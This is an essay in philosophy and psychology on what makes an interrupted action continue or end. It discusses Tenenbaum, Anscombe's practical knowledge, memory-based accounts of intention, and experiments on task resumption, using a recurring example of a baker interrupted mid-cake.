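Tenenbaum has to draw a line somewhere between interrupting an action and abandoning it, because on his view of instrumental rationality, people may give up any end that doesn't serve another end they keep. If the baker who listened until 11:20 had given up the cake at 10:50, she would have done nothing wrong. He illustrates the difference with two cowards who set out to fetch the Holy Grail and learn that a ferocious rabbit guards the way. Sticker keeps the end, and spends the rest of his life taking a few steps towards the rabbit and running back. Shifter decides that she never needed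 the Grail and goes home. Neither gets any nearer to it, but only Sticker is irrational. On Tenenbaum's view, Shifter's cowardice is a limitation of her will that makes her less than ideally rational, but none of her actions is irrational.

Sticker's few steps show that he is still pursuing his end, since he has no other reason to take them. Tenenbaum uses the same argument about procrastinators. Haase suggests that someone who never finishes a book might have been rationally pursuing some other end in writing it. Tenenbaum replies that this is much harder to believe of a grant proposal. Someone who keeps typing one but never completes it must still be pursuing it, because nobody would type one for its own sake.

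In an exchange with Haase about eating gummy bears, Tenenbaum offers another clue, which is whether the agent keeps the same end or takes up a new one. Someone who casually eats one gummy bear after another has a new end with each, while someone who has planned an afternoon snack makes sure beforehand that there will be enough. Likewise, a singer takes painful lessons now for the sake of the singing she is already engaged in, but Tenenbaum thinks an addicted smoker has a new end with each craving. By this test, the baker who uses her eggs for the fair has changed actions, because she beat them for a different cake.

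The case is harder if the baker gives up at 10:24, on hearing that her guests can't come, and takes up the same end again at 10:28, with the same eggs, when they ring to say that they can. She differs from the baker who merely paused only in that, for those four minutes, the end of baking a cake didn't limit what she could do. Tenenbaum's best answer is that a stretch of inactivity is a gap in an action only if the end limits what the agent can do throughout that stretch. But when nothing happens to test this limit, it consists in what the baker would do if something did. If he says that she would refuse her friend's lift because she is baking, he can't also use that refusal to explain what makes it true that she is still baking. Those who believe in a state of intention can appeal to that state instead.

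The theory isn't at fault for being vague about how long a gap can last. The baker never decided how high her sponge had to be, so a theory on which she had to stop at 43 millimetres would attribute to her a preference she never had. Tenenbaum allows that, for some borderline minutes, there may be no fact about whether she stopped in time, or no way for anyone to know. But whether she has given up need not be vague. If she drops her plan at 10:24, she gives up at a definite time, while the eggs are still good.

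Some people give up an activity at no definite moment. A novelist takes a day off, as Tenenbaum's theory allows, and then another, and two years later the manuscript is in a drawer and she isn't sure whether she is still writing it. There may be no fact about when she stopped, or even about whether she has. Haase raises a similar doubt about policies. If a man breaks his rule against drinking and later returns to it, Haase thinks it makes no sense to ask whether he has the same policy or a second one.

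This vagueness is a bigger problem for Tenenbaum, because his verdict on the novelist depends on whether she is still writing the novel. If she is, and has clearly left it too late, she has pursued it irrationally. If she gave it up in time, she has not. In the grant proposal case, he relied on typing that nothing else could explain, but the novelist has not typed for two years.

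## What agents must believe about what they are doing

The novelist with a manuscript in her drawer doesn't know whether she is still writing it. Anscombe thought that people know what they are intentionally doing, so for her this would be enough to show that the novelist isn't writing it intentionally. The baker at the door, however, can say at once that she is baking a cake if her neighbour asks. Perhaps she is still baking intentionally because she knows, or at least believes, that she is baking.

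### Knowledge without observation

Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, formulates Anscombe's claim roughly like this:

An agent is intentionally doing A only if she knows that she is doing A.

Anscombe called this practical knowledge, and held that agents don't get it by watching themselves. According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, she extended an idea that Wittgenstein had applied to people's knowledge of where their limbs are. People can usually tell where their limbs are with their eyes shut. The baker can likewise tell her neighbour what she is doing without looking at the bowl, although she would have to look to find out whether the eggs had gone flat.

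An agent can know what he is doing without doing it intentionally. Russell, in *Acting as a Reason*, imagines someone who dials a friend's number by sitting on his phone. When he hears it ringing he may realise that he is calling somebody, but the call is still an accident, and would be even if he had happened to decide to ring that friend just as he sat down. Russell concludes that an action is intentional only if it is happening because of the agent's knowledge.

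Anscombe made this point with a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, explains the phrase by contrast with her knowledge that the pangolin is endangered. She knows this because it is so. But if she drank her coffee without realising it, she wouldn't be drinking it intentionally, so in this case the fact seems to depend on the knowledge. Campbell takes Anscombe to mean a formal cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is, and not an efficient cause, which brings it about. (*Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on Anscombe's book, argues that she meant both.)

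The difference matters during a pause. At 10:25 the baker's knowledge isn't producing any movement towards the cake, so it can't be the efficient cause of anything she is doing to bake it. It could still be a formal cause, if knowing that she is baking makes the twelve minutes a pause in her baking and not just a conversation. But she can know that she is baking only if she is baking, so it is hard to see how her knowledge could be the only thing that makes this true.

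Anscombe also thought that when practical knowledge goes wrong, the mistake that matters is in what the person does. Suppose Campbell believes she is drinking her own coffee, and a colleague points out that the cup is his. She puts it down and picks up her own, rather than just changing her mind about whose coffee it is and continuing to drink. Campbell argues that intentions are corrected in this way and beliefs are not, so practical knowledge must involve an intention where other knowledge involves a belief. To allow for such knowledge, she adopts John Hyman's account, on which knowing a fact is being able to use it as a reason. The baker has this ability at the door, since she can refuse a lift to the concert on the ground that she is baking. People keep their abilities while they aren't using them, so on Campbell's account the baker can know what she is doing while she thinks only about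 the burst pipe.

### The carbon copier

Davidson's best-known objection to Anscombe is the case of a man who presses hard on a stack of carbon paper, intending to make ten legible copies. He doesn't know whether the writing is reaching the bottom sheet, and isn't at all confident that it is. Davidson thought that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally. The example counts against requiring belief as well as against requiring knowledge.

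Michael Thompson and Will Small reply that practical knowledge is about an action in progress. Normally someone who wants ten copies writes on the top sheet and then checks the stack. If only seven have come through, he sets those aside and writes again on what remains. He has been making ten copies all along and has known it, and he learns from the check that he isn't finished. This reply relies on the broad reading of "is making", and it suits interrupted activities well. If the telephone rings before he checks the stack, he can know throughout the call that he is making ten copies without knowing how many he has.

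In a second version of the case, the man has only one attempt. Thompson and Small accept that he then doesn't know that he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally. If the copies come out, he has been lucky. Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins.

Kirley objects that this confuses a surprise with a fluke. Suppose a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up. She will probably win, so winning wouldn't surprise her, but it would be a fluke, and she wouldn't have won intentionally. A nervous dancer may expect to get a difficult move wrong and be surprised when she gets it right, yet she has performed it intentionally. In Kirley's view, success is a fluke when it doesn't come from knowing how to succeed. The copier with one attempt uses the skill he would use to make two copies, and pressing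 hard is a sensible way to make ten. By contrast, if a chess player knows that one of two procedures will force checkmate but can't remember which, he has only guessed if he picks the right one.

Kirley thinks that Thompson and Small wrongly assume that anyone who knows how to do something also knows that she knows how. For example, Michelle hasn't practised the *Moonlight Sonata* for a long time and wonders whether she can still play it. She then plays it to the end, so she knew how despite her doubts. A defender might reply that, at each point, she at least knows that she can play the notes she is playing. Kirley answers with the example of a deaf pianist who may play just as skilfully but has to ask a friend afterwards how it went.

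This seems to show that intentional action doesn't require confidence of success. But know-how can't replace knowledge in explaining pauses, because a baker who has forgotten about her cake still knows how to bake one.

### Chancy actions

Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, argue that cases like the copier are common, which would make it harder for a defender of Anscombe to treat the copier as an oddity. Their main example is the baseball player Albert Pujols, who batted .359 in 2003, when the major league average was .263. When he got a hit, they say, he got it intentionally, since years of practice explain why he succeeded more often than other players. But he failed nearly two times in three, so he could hardly have known as he swung that he was getting a hit.

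They explain this by saying that knowledge allows less risk of failure than intentional action does. On a common view, someone knows something only if her belief would also be true in most similar situations in which she formed it in the same way. Intentional action requires control, but people can have a good deal of control over something they often fail to do. In one of their examples, Beth tries to crack eggs without letting any run down the side of the bowl. She often fails, but when she succeeds, she does so intentionally.

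Shepherd and Carter also find a tension in Thompson's position. If practical knowledge concerns only what is in progress, it shouldn't matter whether the copies come through. But it must matter, or Thompson would have no reason to compare the man with one attempt to a lottery winner.

Their argument probably casts less doubt on the baker's knowledge at the door than on the batter's. A hit is over almost as soon as it begins, whereas the baker has time to correct her mistakes. Even if half her sponges sink in the oven, she can know at 10:25 that she is baking one, though not that she is baking a good one.

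A weaker claim, which Shepherd and Carter leave open, is that an agent needs to know what she is doing only under some description. Beth meets this condition, because she knows that she is cracking eggs. During a pause, though, the condition is too easy to meet if any description will do, because the baker knows that she is talking to her neighbour. The description would have to be one of the baking, such as "making something for tea".

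### Knowledge that fades

Very long pauses create another difficulty. In *Practical Knowledge First*, Pavese (2022) sets out Juan Piñeros Glasscock's argument about Sisyphus, who has to mop the floors of the Underworld. His water is clean at noon but gradually gets dirtier, and by midnight it is filthier than the floors. The argument assumes that anyone intentionally doing something knows that she is intentionally doing it. It also assumes that if someone knows she is in a certain condition, she is also in that condition in all very similar cases.

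The argument also applies to the novelist. On her first day off, she is intentionally writing a novel. By the first assumption, she knows this, so by the second, she is still intentionally writing it the next day, when her situation is hardly different. If we repeat these steps, we must conclude that she is still intentionally writing it two years later, even if she has completely given it up by then.

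Bob Beddor and Pavese reply that an agent needs to know only that she is doing the thing, not that she is doing it intentionally. If Sisyphus knows that he is cleaning the floor, it follows that he is still cleaning it a moment later, but not that he is doing so intentionally, so the argument can't be repeated for the next moment. This reply works for cleaning a floor, which someone can do by accident. But it seems that nobody can write a novel by accident, so the problem returns for the novelist, though Beddor and Pavese deny that there are any actions people can only do intentionally. One could also reject the assumption about similar cases. Otherwise, there must have been days when the novelist was intentionally writing her novel without knowing it, which seems reasonable for a project that ended so gradually.

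### Four distracted bakers

There are three main positions on what the baker must know or believe to be baking intentionally. On the knowledge view, she is intentionally baking only if she knows that she is. On a weaker belief view, she must believe it but needn't know it. On the third view, it is enough that she is baking and that her intention and skill explain her baking in the right way, whether or not she believes that she is baking.

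Some philosophers hold a belief view because they think an intention is itself a kind of belief. *Acting as a Reason* objects that forming an intention would then be wishful thinking, since wanting to do something would lead someone to believe she is doing it before she has evidence that she is. David Velleman replies that such a belief makes itself true, and so produces its own evidence. But Russell points out that the evidence comes only after she has formed the belief. He adds that a man can intend to repair his television by hitting it while fairly sure he is making it worse.

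Consider four bakers. The first is on the telephone while her eggs sit in the bowl, too absorbed in the call to think about them. The second has put her cake in the oven, gone upstairs and forgotten it, but would remember if she smelled it baking. The third has done the same, but nothing will remind her, and her son will take the cake out. The fourth is folding in the flour and wrongly believes she has already added salt.

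| Is she still intentionally baking a cake? | Knowledge view | Belief view | View without belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed in a call | Yes, if she can know it without thinking of it | Yes, if she can believe it without thinking of it | Yes |
| Forgotten until the smell | Only if she still has the knowledge | Only if she still has the belief | Only if she still has the intention |
| Forgotten for good | No | No | No, if she has lost the intention |
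| Wrong about the salt | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first baker's case is easy to explain if her knowledge and belief are standing states that she had before the call. But Pavese considers a driver who gets home on autopilot and a cabinet-maker immersed in his work, neither of whom seems to form beliefs about what he is doing. She suggests that an agent may only need to be in a position to know what she is doing, meaning that if she believed she was doing it, she would know it.

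Pavese later proposes a stricter condition, which is hard to meet during a pause. An agent who is intentionally doing A must know, of something else she is doing, that she is doing it in order to do A. The condition is meant to rule out cases like a clown who trips on his way to the stage. His training lets him recognise that he is tumbling, but he isn't moving in any way in order to tumble. The baker on the telephone isn't doing anything in order to bake either. Pavese could say that the baker is still beating eggs and folding in flour in the broad sense, but this would count steps she has finished or not yet begun as things she is doing.

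The second baker is the hardest to classify. If the smell reminds her of the cake, she recovers something she already had, and we might say that she knew all along. If she merely works out from the smell that there must be a cake in the oven, she knows about it in the way her son would. The weaker condition about being in a position to know doesn't distinguish these cases, because in either case she would know once she believed it. For the same reason, even the third baker may meet it, since she would know about her cake if she happened to look through the oven door.

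If the third baker's intention has gone, she isn't intentionally baking on any of the views. But when the cake is on the table, most people would say that she baked it on purpose, since she meant to make it and did all the work. If they are right, an action can be intentional as a whole even though the agent stopped intending it before it was finished. This is easier to accept here because the oven finishes the cake without her. If she had forgotten it with the eggs still in the bowl, it would never have been baked.

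The fourth baker is right that she is baking a cake but wrong about how far she has got. The views differ only about whether she is intentionally baking a cake with salt in it. Suppose that she always tastes the mixture, finds it flat and adds the salt before putting the mixture in the tin. Then, like the copier who checks his stack, she can have known all along that she was making a salted cake. If she tastes it only because her son drops a spoon into it, her belief came true by luck and wasn't knowledge. She can still have been making a salted cake intentionally, both on the belief view and on a view that doesn't require belief. In either case, "the salt is in" was a mistake about the mixture, not in performance. Anscombe, as Campbell quotes her, spoke of "two knowledges" in any operation, one of what the agent is doing and one of what is happening to her materials.

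### What she has to know when she comes back

When the first baker puts down the telephone, she may need to believe that a cake is under way, that the eggs and sugar are ready but the flour isn't in, and that folding comes next. She can lose any one of these beliefs and keep the others. A helper who has just come in may know that the flour goes in next but not what is already in the bowl.

According to McDowell, an agent's ability to go on with an activity depends on keeping track of her progress, and psychologists have studied how people lose their place after an interruption. But a baker who loses her place can often find it again by looking in the bowl, or at the recipe if she has forgotten the next step. We would still say she was making the same cake.

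It is different if she has to infer, from beaten eggs on the counter and flour on her sleeve, that she was in the middle of baking a cake. She then believes it, but she may still have to decide whether to go on. A baker can also resume without having firmly believed that there was still a cake to finish. If she hears a crash from the kitchen during the call, she may expect to find the bowl on the floor. When she finds that only a saucepan fell, she folds in the flour. She had intended all along to do so if she could, much as the copier intended to make ten copies without being confident that he was making them.

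A note on the counter could replace some of this. Suppose she writes "Sponge for tea. Eggs and sugar done, no salt yet. Flour next." If the note is accurate and nobody has touched the bowl, it is a better record of her progress and the next step than most people's memory. It is weaker evidence that the cake is still under way, because she might have given up since writing it.

In *Memory and Commitment to Do*, Grünbaum describes someone who stops assembling a piece of Ikea furniture to have lunch and carries on afterwards. Grünbaum argues that this person must have retained the commitment itself, not just the belief that he had one. Someone who only remembered facts about his morning would have to decide again whether to finish. Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento* is the extreme case. He can't form new long-term memories, so he leaves himself notes. When he reads "Find him and kill him",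 he can't tell whether he still has to do it, has already done it or was writing down an order for someone else. The note doesn't give him the intention, and putting such notes inside his brain wouldn't help, because he would still have to interpret them.

As Grünbaum acknowledges, Shelby has lost much more than his commitments, whereas an ordinary baker who reads her own note has a good idea of why she wrote it. She might also make a habit of following all her notes without deliberating each time, but that habit would have to exist outside the notes. So a note can prompt an intention she still has, or lead her to form another, but it can't be all that persists. The same question arises for software agents that keep their plan in a file.

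*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) makes a related argument against models on which people choose only their next step. In these models, memory supplies information about the options and their likely rewards. According to the abstract, this can't satisfactorily explain how someone who has to do an unpleasant task before Friday plans it for early in the week and then does it when they could easily postpone it. Likewise, the baker could believe everything in her note and still go on listening to the radio.

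### Staying ready to attend

The philosopher Wayne Wu thinks of an intention as a kind of memory. In *Précis of Movements of the Mind*, he argues that to make someone forget what she is doing while she is doing it, we would have to erase her intention. Her "agentive momentum" might carry the action forward for a short time, but if someone asked why she was doing it, she wouldn't know what to say. The third baker's cake, by contrast, goes on baking because the oven works without her, not because of any momentum in her action.

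Wu connects intention with working memory, the system that psychologists believe keeps information available for a current task. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram introduced the term in 1960 for the memory in which people hold a plan while they carry it out. Wu thinks an intention changes constantly as the agent acts. The baker starts with a general intention to remove any eggshell that falls into the bowl. When she sees a piece of shell by the whisk, she intends to remove that piece. Wu treats this change as a small instance of practical reasoning. In *Movements of the Mind. Post 3*, he says that people can report what they are doing without observing it because they have access to this changing plan. He avoids calling this access "knowledge", so he doesn't have to settle Anscombe's dispute with Davidson.

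An intention of this kind also makes the agent vigilant, which for Wu means ready to attend to whatever matters for the task. He adds this readiness to the idea of a standing belief. Two bakers may both believe that there is a cake in the oven while they talk on the telephone, but only one is ready to act on that belief. That baker notices the first hint of burning, while the other doesn't notice until the kitchen is full of smoke. Vigilance could therefore be part of the answer to Paul's question about what brings Tenenbaum's baker back from the radio.

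Wu supports the idea with experiments in which people repeated words they heard in one ear while someone spoke their name in the other. Shepherd, reviewing Wu's book, explains that people with a high working memory capacity noticed their names much less often than others did. When the experimenters told people to listen for their names as well, those with a high capacity noticed them more often. Wu concludes that both groups had the same intention, set by the instructions, but that it was more active in some people than in others. Shepherd isn't convinced, and suggests that the groups may have had slightly different intentions. He also mentions motivation and skill at directing attention as possible explanations, and doubts that working memory is unified enough to explain what an intention is.

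Pauses raise a further problem, because an agent seems able to keep an intention without staying vigilant. A gripping telephone call may take up the working memory that the baker was using for her cake, so that she stops listening for the timer. If the caller asks what she is doing, she can still answer correctly that she is baking a cake. Grünbaum allows for this by placing the commitment in long-term memory, from which it can become active again when she returns. Wu's account would then describe her intention only while she is working or listening for the timer, and something else would have to preserve it the rest of the time.

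Storing an intention may also change it. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) describes someone who intends to follow a certain career and never reconsiders, but finds months later that the plan no longer moves her as it did. According to the abstract, memory can gradually alter both how attractive a plan seems and what it is a plan to do. An intention to take a particular job might become an intention to have that sort of career, making a job she had once ruled out acceptable. The baker who froze her sponge layers and went abroad might similarly come home intending only to make some kind of pudding with them. If she then made a trifle, she would have kept an intention all year without deciding to change it, but it would be hard to say she had resumed the cake.

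## How people resume, or fail to resume, interrupted tasks

Psychologists have to infer intentions from what real people do, whether in experiments, at work or after an illness has affected their ability to carry things through, whereas a philosopher can stipulate that an imaginary baker has kept her intention.

### Going back and remembering

Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, trace this research to the German psychologist Kurt Lewin, who proposed in 1926 that forming an intention creates a tension that acts on a person much as a need does. Objects connected with the intention then attract her, so the sight of beaten eggs would draw the baker towards the flour. Carrying out the intention releases the tension, but an interruption leaves it in place. If Lewin was right, people should return to unfinished tasks when they can and remember them better than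 finished ones.

Bluma Zeigarnik tested the prediction about memory in 1927. In her first experiment she gave 32 adults and children about twenty tasks, interrupted half of them midway, and then asked which tasks they could recall. Interrupted tasks made up 61 per cent of those recalled. A year later Maria Ovsiankina studied whether people return to interrupted tasks. She gave 28 people between eight and twelve tasks each. After an interruption, she sometimes let them do as they liked and sometimes pressed a new task on them to see if they would resist it. The rate of return was 91 per cent, counting people who only showed a tendency to go back.

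Ghibellini and Meier combined these results with those of later studies, 59 publications in all.

| Measure | Original study | Pooled result | Publications pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted tasks recalled for each finished task recalled | 1.61 | 0.99 | 38 |
| Interrupted tasks as a share of all tasks recalled | 61% | 49% | 14 |
| People who went back to an interrupted task | 91% | 67% | 21 |

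People tend to return to interrupted tasks, but on average they remember unfinished tasks no better than finished ones. Eight publications, including Zeigarnik's, gave enough detail to calculate a standardised effect size, which was 0.15, a small advantage for unfinished tasks.

Zeigarnik herself reported a ratio of 1.90 for interrupted to finished tasks recalled, because she averaged each person's ratio. Ghibellini and Meier show how this inflates the result. Suppose one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four finished ones, and another recalls four interrupted and eight finished. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, although together they recalled twelve of each kind.

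Even without this inflation, her result was much stronger than most later ones. Ghibellini and Meier suggest that this was because people in the 1920s held professors in awe and could absorb themselves in a task more easily than people with mobile phones can. This is hard to test, and their pooled figures give it little support. The ratio of interrupted to completed tasks recalled was lowest (0.88) when experimenters presented the tasks as a measure of ability, and highest (1.07) when they kept the atmosphere relaxed. In a 1953 study, however, ambitious participants recalled more unfinished tasks in a competitive atmosphere, so the effect may depend on how well the setting suits the person.

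The finding about return matters more to the baker's case than the finding about recall, because an intention can persist as a standing state without making the unfinished cake come to mind more readily than the bread she finished yesterday. Together, the two findings suggest that people return to unfinished tasks for some reason other than remembering them better.

The figure of 67 per cent is only a rough guide. Ghibellini and Meier call it well above the chance rate of 50 per cent, but there is no reason to expect people who have no intention to return to a task to resume it half the time. Someone alone in a room with a half-finished jigsaw and nothing else to do might well resume it nine times in ten. Ghibellini and Meier say that the methods varied too much for them to calculate a baseline, and that readers should treat the figure as indicative. The rates ranged from 36 per cent in a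 study of children, some of whom had mental disabilities, to 100 per cent among twenty students with a puzzle. More than a quarter of all the participants came from one online experiment of 2020, which interrupted 875 people in a computer game with a message about a network problem that asked them to wait sixty seconds. About three-quarters dismissed the message and went on playing.

In other experiments, people were more likely to return to an interrupted task if it was attractive, and less likely if they had done something similar in the meantime. If the baker's neighbour had let her ice a cake next door, she might feel less need to finish her own. The second finding suggests that the aim that lasts through an interruption is sometimes rather general, so another activity can partly satisfy it.

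In a 1982 study, people who knew in advance that they would be paid for taking part went back to an interrupted jigsaw less often. The experimenters concluded that their goal was to take part, not to finish the jigsaw. If so, the interruption didn't stop what they were mainly doing. Asking Anscombe's question "Why?" would have shown the difference, since one person was fitting pieces together to complete a picture and another to earn a fee.

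None of this shows that people who went back had kept their intention. Someone who returns to a half-finished game may have meant to finish it all along, or may see it on the screen and feel like playing. A 1986 study found that people often kept doing puzzles after completing the ones they had been set, so interest alone can keep someone at a task. Resumption is a behaviour, so the baker who gave up on her tea-time cake and then used the eggs for the school fair would count as having resumed in all of these experiments.

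### How a suspended goal fades

Psychologists have since replaced Lewin's tension with activation, which is roughly how easily an item comes to mind. In 1993 Thomas Goschke and Julius Kuhl argued that an intention's activation stays unusually high until the person carries it out. They had people learn two short scripts of actions such as spreading a tablecloth, then told them which one they would perform and which they would only watch someone else perform. People were quicker to recognise words from the script they were going to perform.

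Altmann and Trafton (2002) argue in *Memory for goals* that intentions need no special kind of memory. They think psychologists borrowed the idea from computer programs that keep their goals in a stack, with the newest on top. When the program completes that goal, the one beneath comes back exactly as it was. People forget goals and confuse their order, so the end of the conversation would not automatically return the baker to her cake. In the experiment with the scripts, the instruction stayed on the screen for two seconds before the memory test, which left time to rehearse. Altmann and Trafton predict that the advantage would shrink if people could not rehearse.

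In their model, a person acts on whichever goal is most active at the time. The activation *m* of a goal depends on how often she has retrieved it (*n*) and how long ago she formed it (*T*):

m = ln(n/√T)

Each retrieval makes the goal more active, and it becomes less active over time. If its activation falls below zero, the person can't retrieve it without help. Someone who only rehearses a goal can retrieve it about ten times a second, and the numbers in Altmann and Trafton's example are correct if *T* is measured in tenths of a second.

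Suppose that when the bell rings, the baker spends a second and a half thinking "flour next", which gives her fifteen retrievals. She then goes to the door and doesn't think about the cake again.

| Time since she formed the goal | T | n | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 15 | 15 | 1.35 |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 15 | 0.41 |
| 22.5 seconds | 225 | 15 | 0 |
| 12 minutes | 7,200 | 15 | −1.73 |

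Her goal is out of reach before the neighbour has got to the pipe. To keep it at zero for the whole twelve minutes she would need about 85 retrievals, or some seven more seconds of rehearsal. (The formula treats the retrievals as evenly spaced, so it is only approximate for a single burst at the start.)

Rehearsing a goal for too long can cause problems, because old goals stay in memory and interfere with new ones. Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a pile of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free a large disk, a player has to set that goal aside and move the smaller disks first. A new goal arises about every seven seconds. With half a second of rehearsal, a goal's activation drops below zero after two and a half seconds, long before the next goal arises. With three seconds of rehearsal,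 it stays above zero for a minute and a half, but so does the activation of earlier goals, and the player is more likely to retrieve the wrong one. The best compromise is between one and two seconds of rehearsal. Real players took about 2.4 seconds for each goal when they had to plan, which leaves a little time after rehearsal to use the goal. The fit is reasonable but relies on rough estimates from one set of data.

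According to the model, a suspended goal normally becomes too weak to guide action until a cue reactivates it. The cue can be an object or a thought, but the person must have had it in mind together with the goal before turning to something else. If the baker looked at the bowl while thinking about the flour, seeing the bowl at 10:32 can raise her goal's activation above that of competing goals. If she was at the sink with her back to the table, seeing the bowl may help her less.

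Most interruptions allow a moment to form this link. A telephone, for example, rings before anyone has to talk. Trafton (2003) reports an experiment in which some people had eight seconds' warning of an interruption and others had none. Those with a warning prepared more, judging by what they said aloud, and got back to work faster. The others became faster with practice, so people seem to adapt even to abrupt interruptions.

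Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving a related puzzle, the Tower of London. People took longer to retrieve a goal the longer it had been suspended, as the formula would suggest, and also when the interruption was more complicated. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, studied more than 13,000 interruptions and found that people's responses kept getting faster for about fifteen seconds after each one. Altmann and Trafton think this happens because people retrieve what they had in mind piece by piece.

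The model also helps explain why people take their cash from a machine and leave the card behind. While they still want the cash, that goal keeps the later steps active, but once they have it, the goal no longer supports the last step, taking the card. A baker who takes her cake out and leaves the oven on makes the same kind of mistake. She never decided to leave the oven on, and if asked beforehand, she would have said she meant to turn it off.

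The model doesn't clearly distinguish a pause from a lapse. At 10:25 the goal's activation may be exactly the same in the baker who will see the bowl and carry on as in the one who will leave by the other door and find her eggs at noon. They differ only in whether they will meet the cue, and at 10:25 neither has met it yet. So the model leaves open whether the baker who forgets her cake has lost her intention or still has it. Activation doesn't mark abandonment either. If the baker gives up at 10:24, her goal fades along the same curve as before, and she will need to remember something further, or look at her reasons, to know that she no longer wants to act on it.

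### Losing one's place in three seconds

The interruptions in these experiments lasted long enough for people to become absorbed in something else. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, wanted to know how short an interruption could be and still do harm. They taught 300 students a seven-step task, with one step for each letter of UNRAVEL. Each step was a choice about a letter and a digit on a screen. For U, the student said whether one of the characters was underlined or in italics; for N, whether the letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it; for R, whether a character was red or yellow. After L, the student began again at U.

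Because the word gave the order of the steps, students didn't have to learn it. Each step had its own pair of keys, so a student's answer showed which step she thought she was on. About every six steps, a few random characters replaced the display, and she had to type them before going on. Two hundred students typed four characters each time, and the other hundred typed two.

| Characters to type | Average interruption | Wrong step immediately afterwards | Wrong step on the four steps after that |
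|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Two | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

An interruption of under three seconds more than doubled the rate of these errors. It took no longer than an ordinary step of the task, so the passing of time can't be the whole explanation. Altmann and colleagues think typing the characters draws attention away from the current step, which otherwise helps bring the next one to mind. Without an interruption, students were more likely to skip a step than to repeat one, but after the longer interruptions they were more likely to repeat the step they had just done.

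The interruptions did not make students worse at the choices themselves. A student who lost her place and answered R when she should have answered A could still tell red from yellow as well as ever. She was also still pursuing the task and remembered what it was. Of the beliefs a baker may need when she returns to her bowl, the student had lost only the one about how far she had got. Such errors are therefore poor evidence that someone has lost an intention. They support McDowell's point that an agent needs to keep track of her progress, and show that this ability can fail within seconds.

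In most earlier experiments, interruptions slowed people down without causing more errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the displays in many of those experiments gave people more information for working out where they were in the task. The UNRAVEL display changed at random and, unlike the baker's bowl, showed no trace of the previous step.

Experiments like this one can measure how difficult it is to resume a task, but they can't show whether people would have resumed if left to themselves. The instructions told the students to pick up where they had left off, and the next step appeared as soon as they had typed the characters. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* even defines an interruption as a break that someone makes "with the intention to resume and complete the original task". Research that uses this definition assumes that the intention persists, so it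 can't count that as a finding. The paper's participants, who were gathering information for a choice, seem to have remembered part of what they had found out and built on that, and on the whole they chose no worse.

### Storing a decision or deciding again

When the baker sees her bowl at 10:32, she may still hold her original decision to finish the cake, or she may decide again from remembered facts, so quickly that she doesn't notice. Grünbaum thought that the interrupted furniture builder must have kept the commitment itself.

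*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* contrasts this kind of view, which the abstract also associates with Søren Kyllingsbæk, with the view that people only ever decide what to do next. On the second view, people keep working on a long project because their values and beliefs about the world stay much the same, so each new decision continues what the last one began. Many computational models of reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses past rewards to estimate which choice is best, work this way.

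The abstract describes three ways a defender of these models could explain how someone who has to do an unpleasant task before Friday does it on Tuesday. One is that the task can't have been so unpleasant, since people's actions reveal their preferences. But if every action proves that the agent preferred it, nobody could ever observe a person sticking to a plan against her preference, so the explanation is true but uninformative.

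Another, more plausible explanation is that she works out how the risk of missing the deadline grows with each delay and adopts a policy of not putting things off. But the policy has to last from Sunday to Tuesday, and she has to stick to it on Tuesday when she is tempted to watch television. A policy that meets both conditions seems to differ from a stored intention only in being more general.

The last explanation is that she joins several steps into a single unit by imagining the early part of the week in advance, and can choose that unit as a whole. This would explain why she gets through the steps once she has begun. It seems less able to explain why she begins on Tuesday when Wednesday would do.

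The abstract rejects all three explanations, but it only outlines an argument and presents no experiment, so a defender of the models may yet find a better reply. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, show what a working alternative could look like. They extend the 2002 model to prospective memory (memory for things one has to do later) and fit it to data from a well-known type of experiment. In such a model, memory stores goals. But the modellers built in the rule that a person acts on her most active goal, so we can't tell from a good fit whether she retrieves a commitment or a fact that she then acts on for other reasons.

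Ordinary interruptions are a poor way to decide between the two views, because both usually predict the same behavior. At 10:32 the baker is half an hour from finishing a cake that she still wants. She will go back to the bowl whether she stored her decision or decides afresh.

A better test would use people who would not choose to finish the task if they were deciding afresh. One could offer interrupted bakers something slightly more attractive than finishing, and make the same offer to people who had just come across an identical half-made cake and never decided to bake it. If the bakers turned the offer down more often, current values alone could hardly explain it, though the bakers might simply dislike wasting their own work. Wera Mahler came fairly close to this test in a 1933 experiment. She interrupted people and offered them interesting alternatives, and they still went back to the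 original task. Interpreting that result would also require knowing how much they would have liked the alternatives if they had never started the task.

### Doctors who do not go back

Outside the laboratory, people have many more reasons not to return to a task, and usually nobody puts it back in front of them. In 2006 and 2007, an observer followed forty doctors in the emergency department of an Australian teaching hospital on weekdays, for about 210 hours in total. The observer recorded an interruption whenever a doctor stopped a task to deal with something else. If the doctor kept writing a prescription while answering a colleague, the observer recorded this as multitasking.

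The doctors were interrupted 6.6 times an hour. Other demands interrupted 881 of the 8,369 tasks they began. The doctors had not returned to 163 of those 881 tasks (18.5 per cent) when the observer stopped watching.

The 163 cases could include abandonments, lapses and long pauses, so they don't give a rate of forgetting. Some of the doctors no doubt forgot, but others may have decided that the task no longer needed doing, or left it to a colleague. The observation sessions lasted about an hour and a half on average, so some doctors may have gone back to the task after the observer had left. An observer can't tell these cases apart just by watching. The observer would have had to ask each doctor what she still meant to do, and the question would have reminded her of the task.

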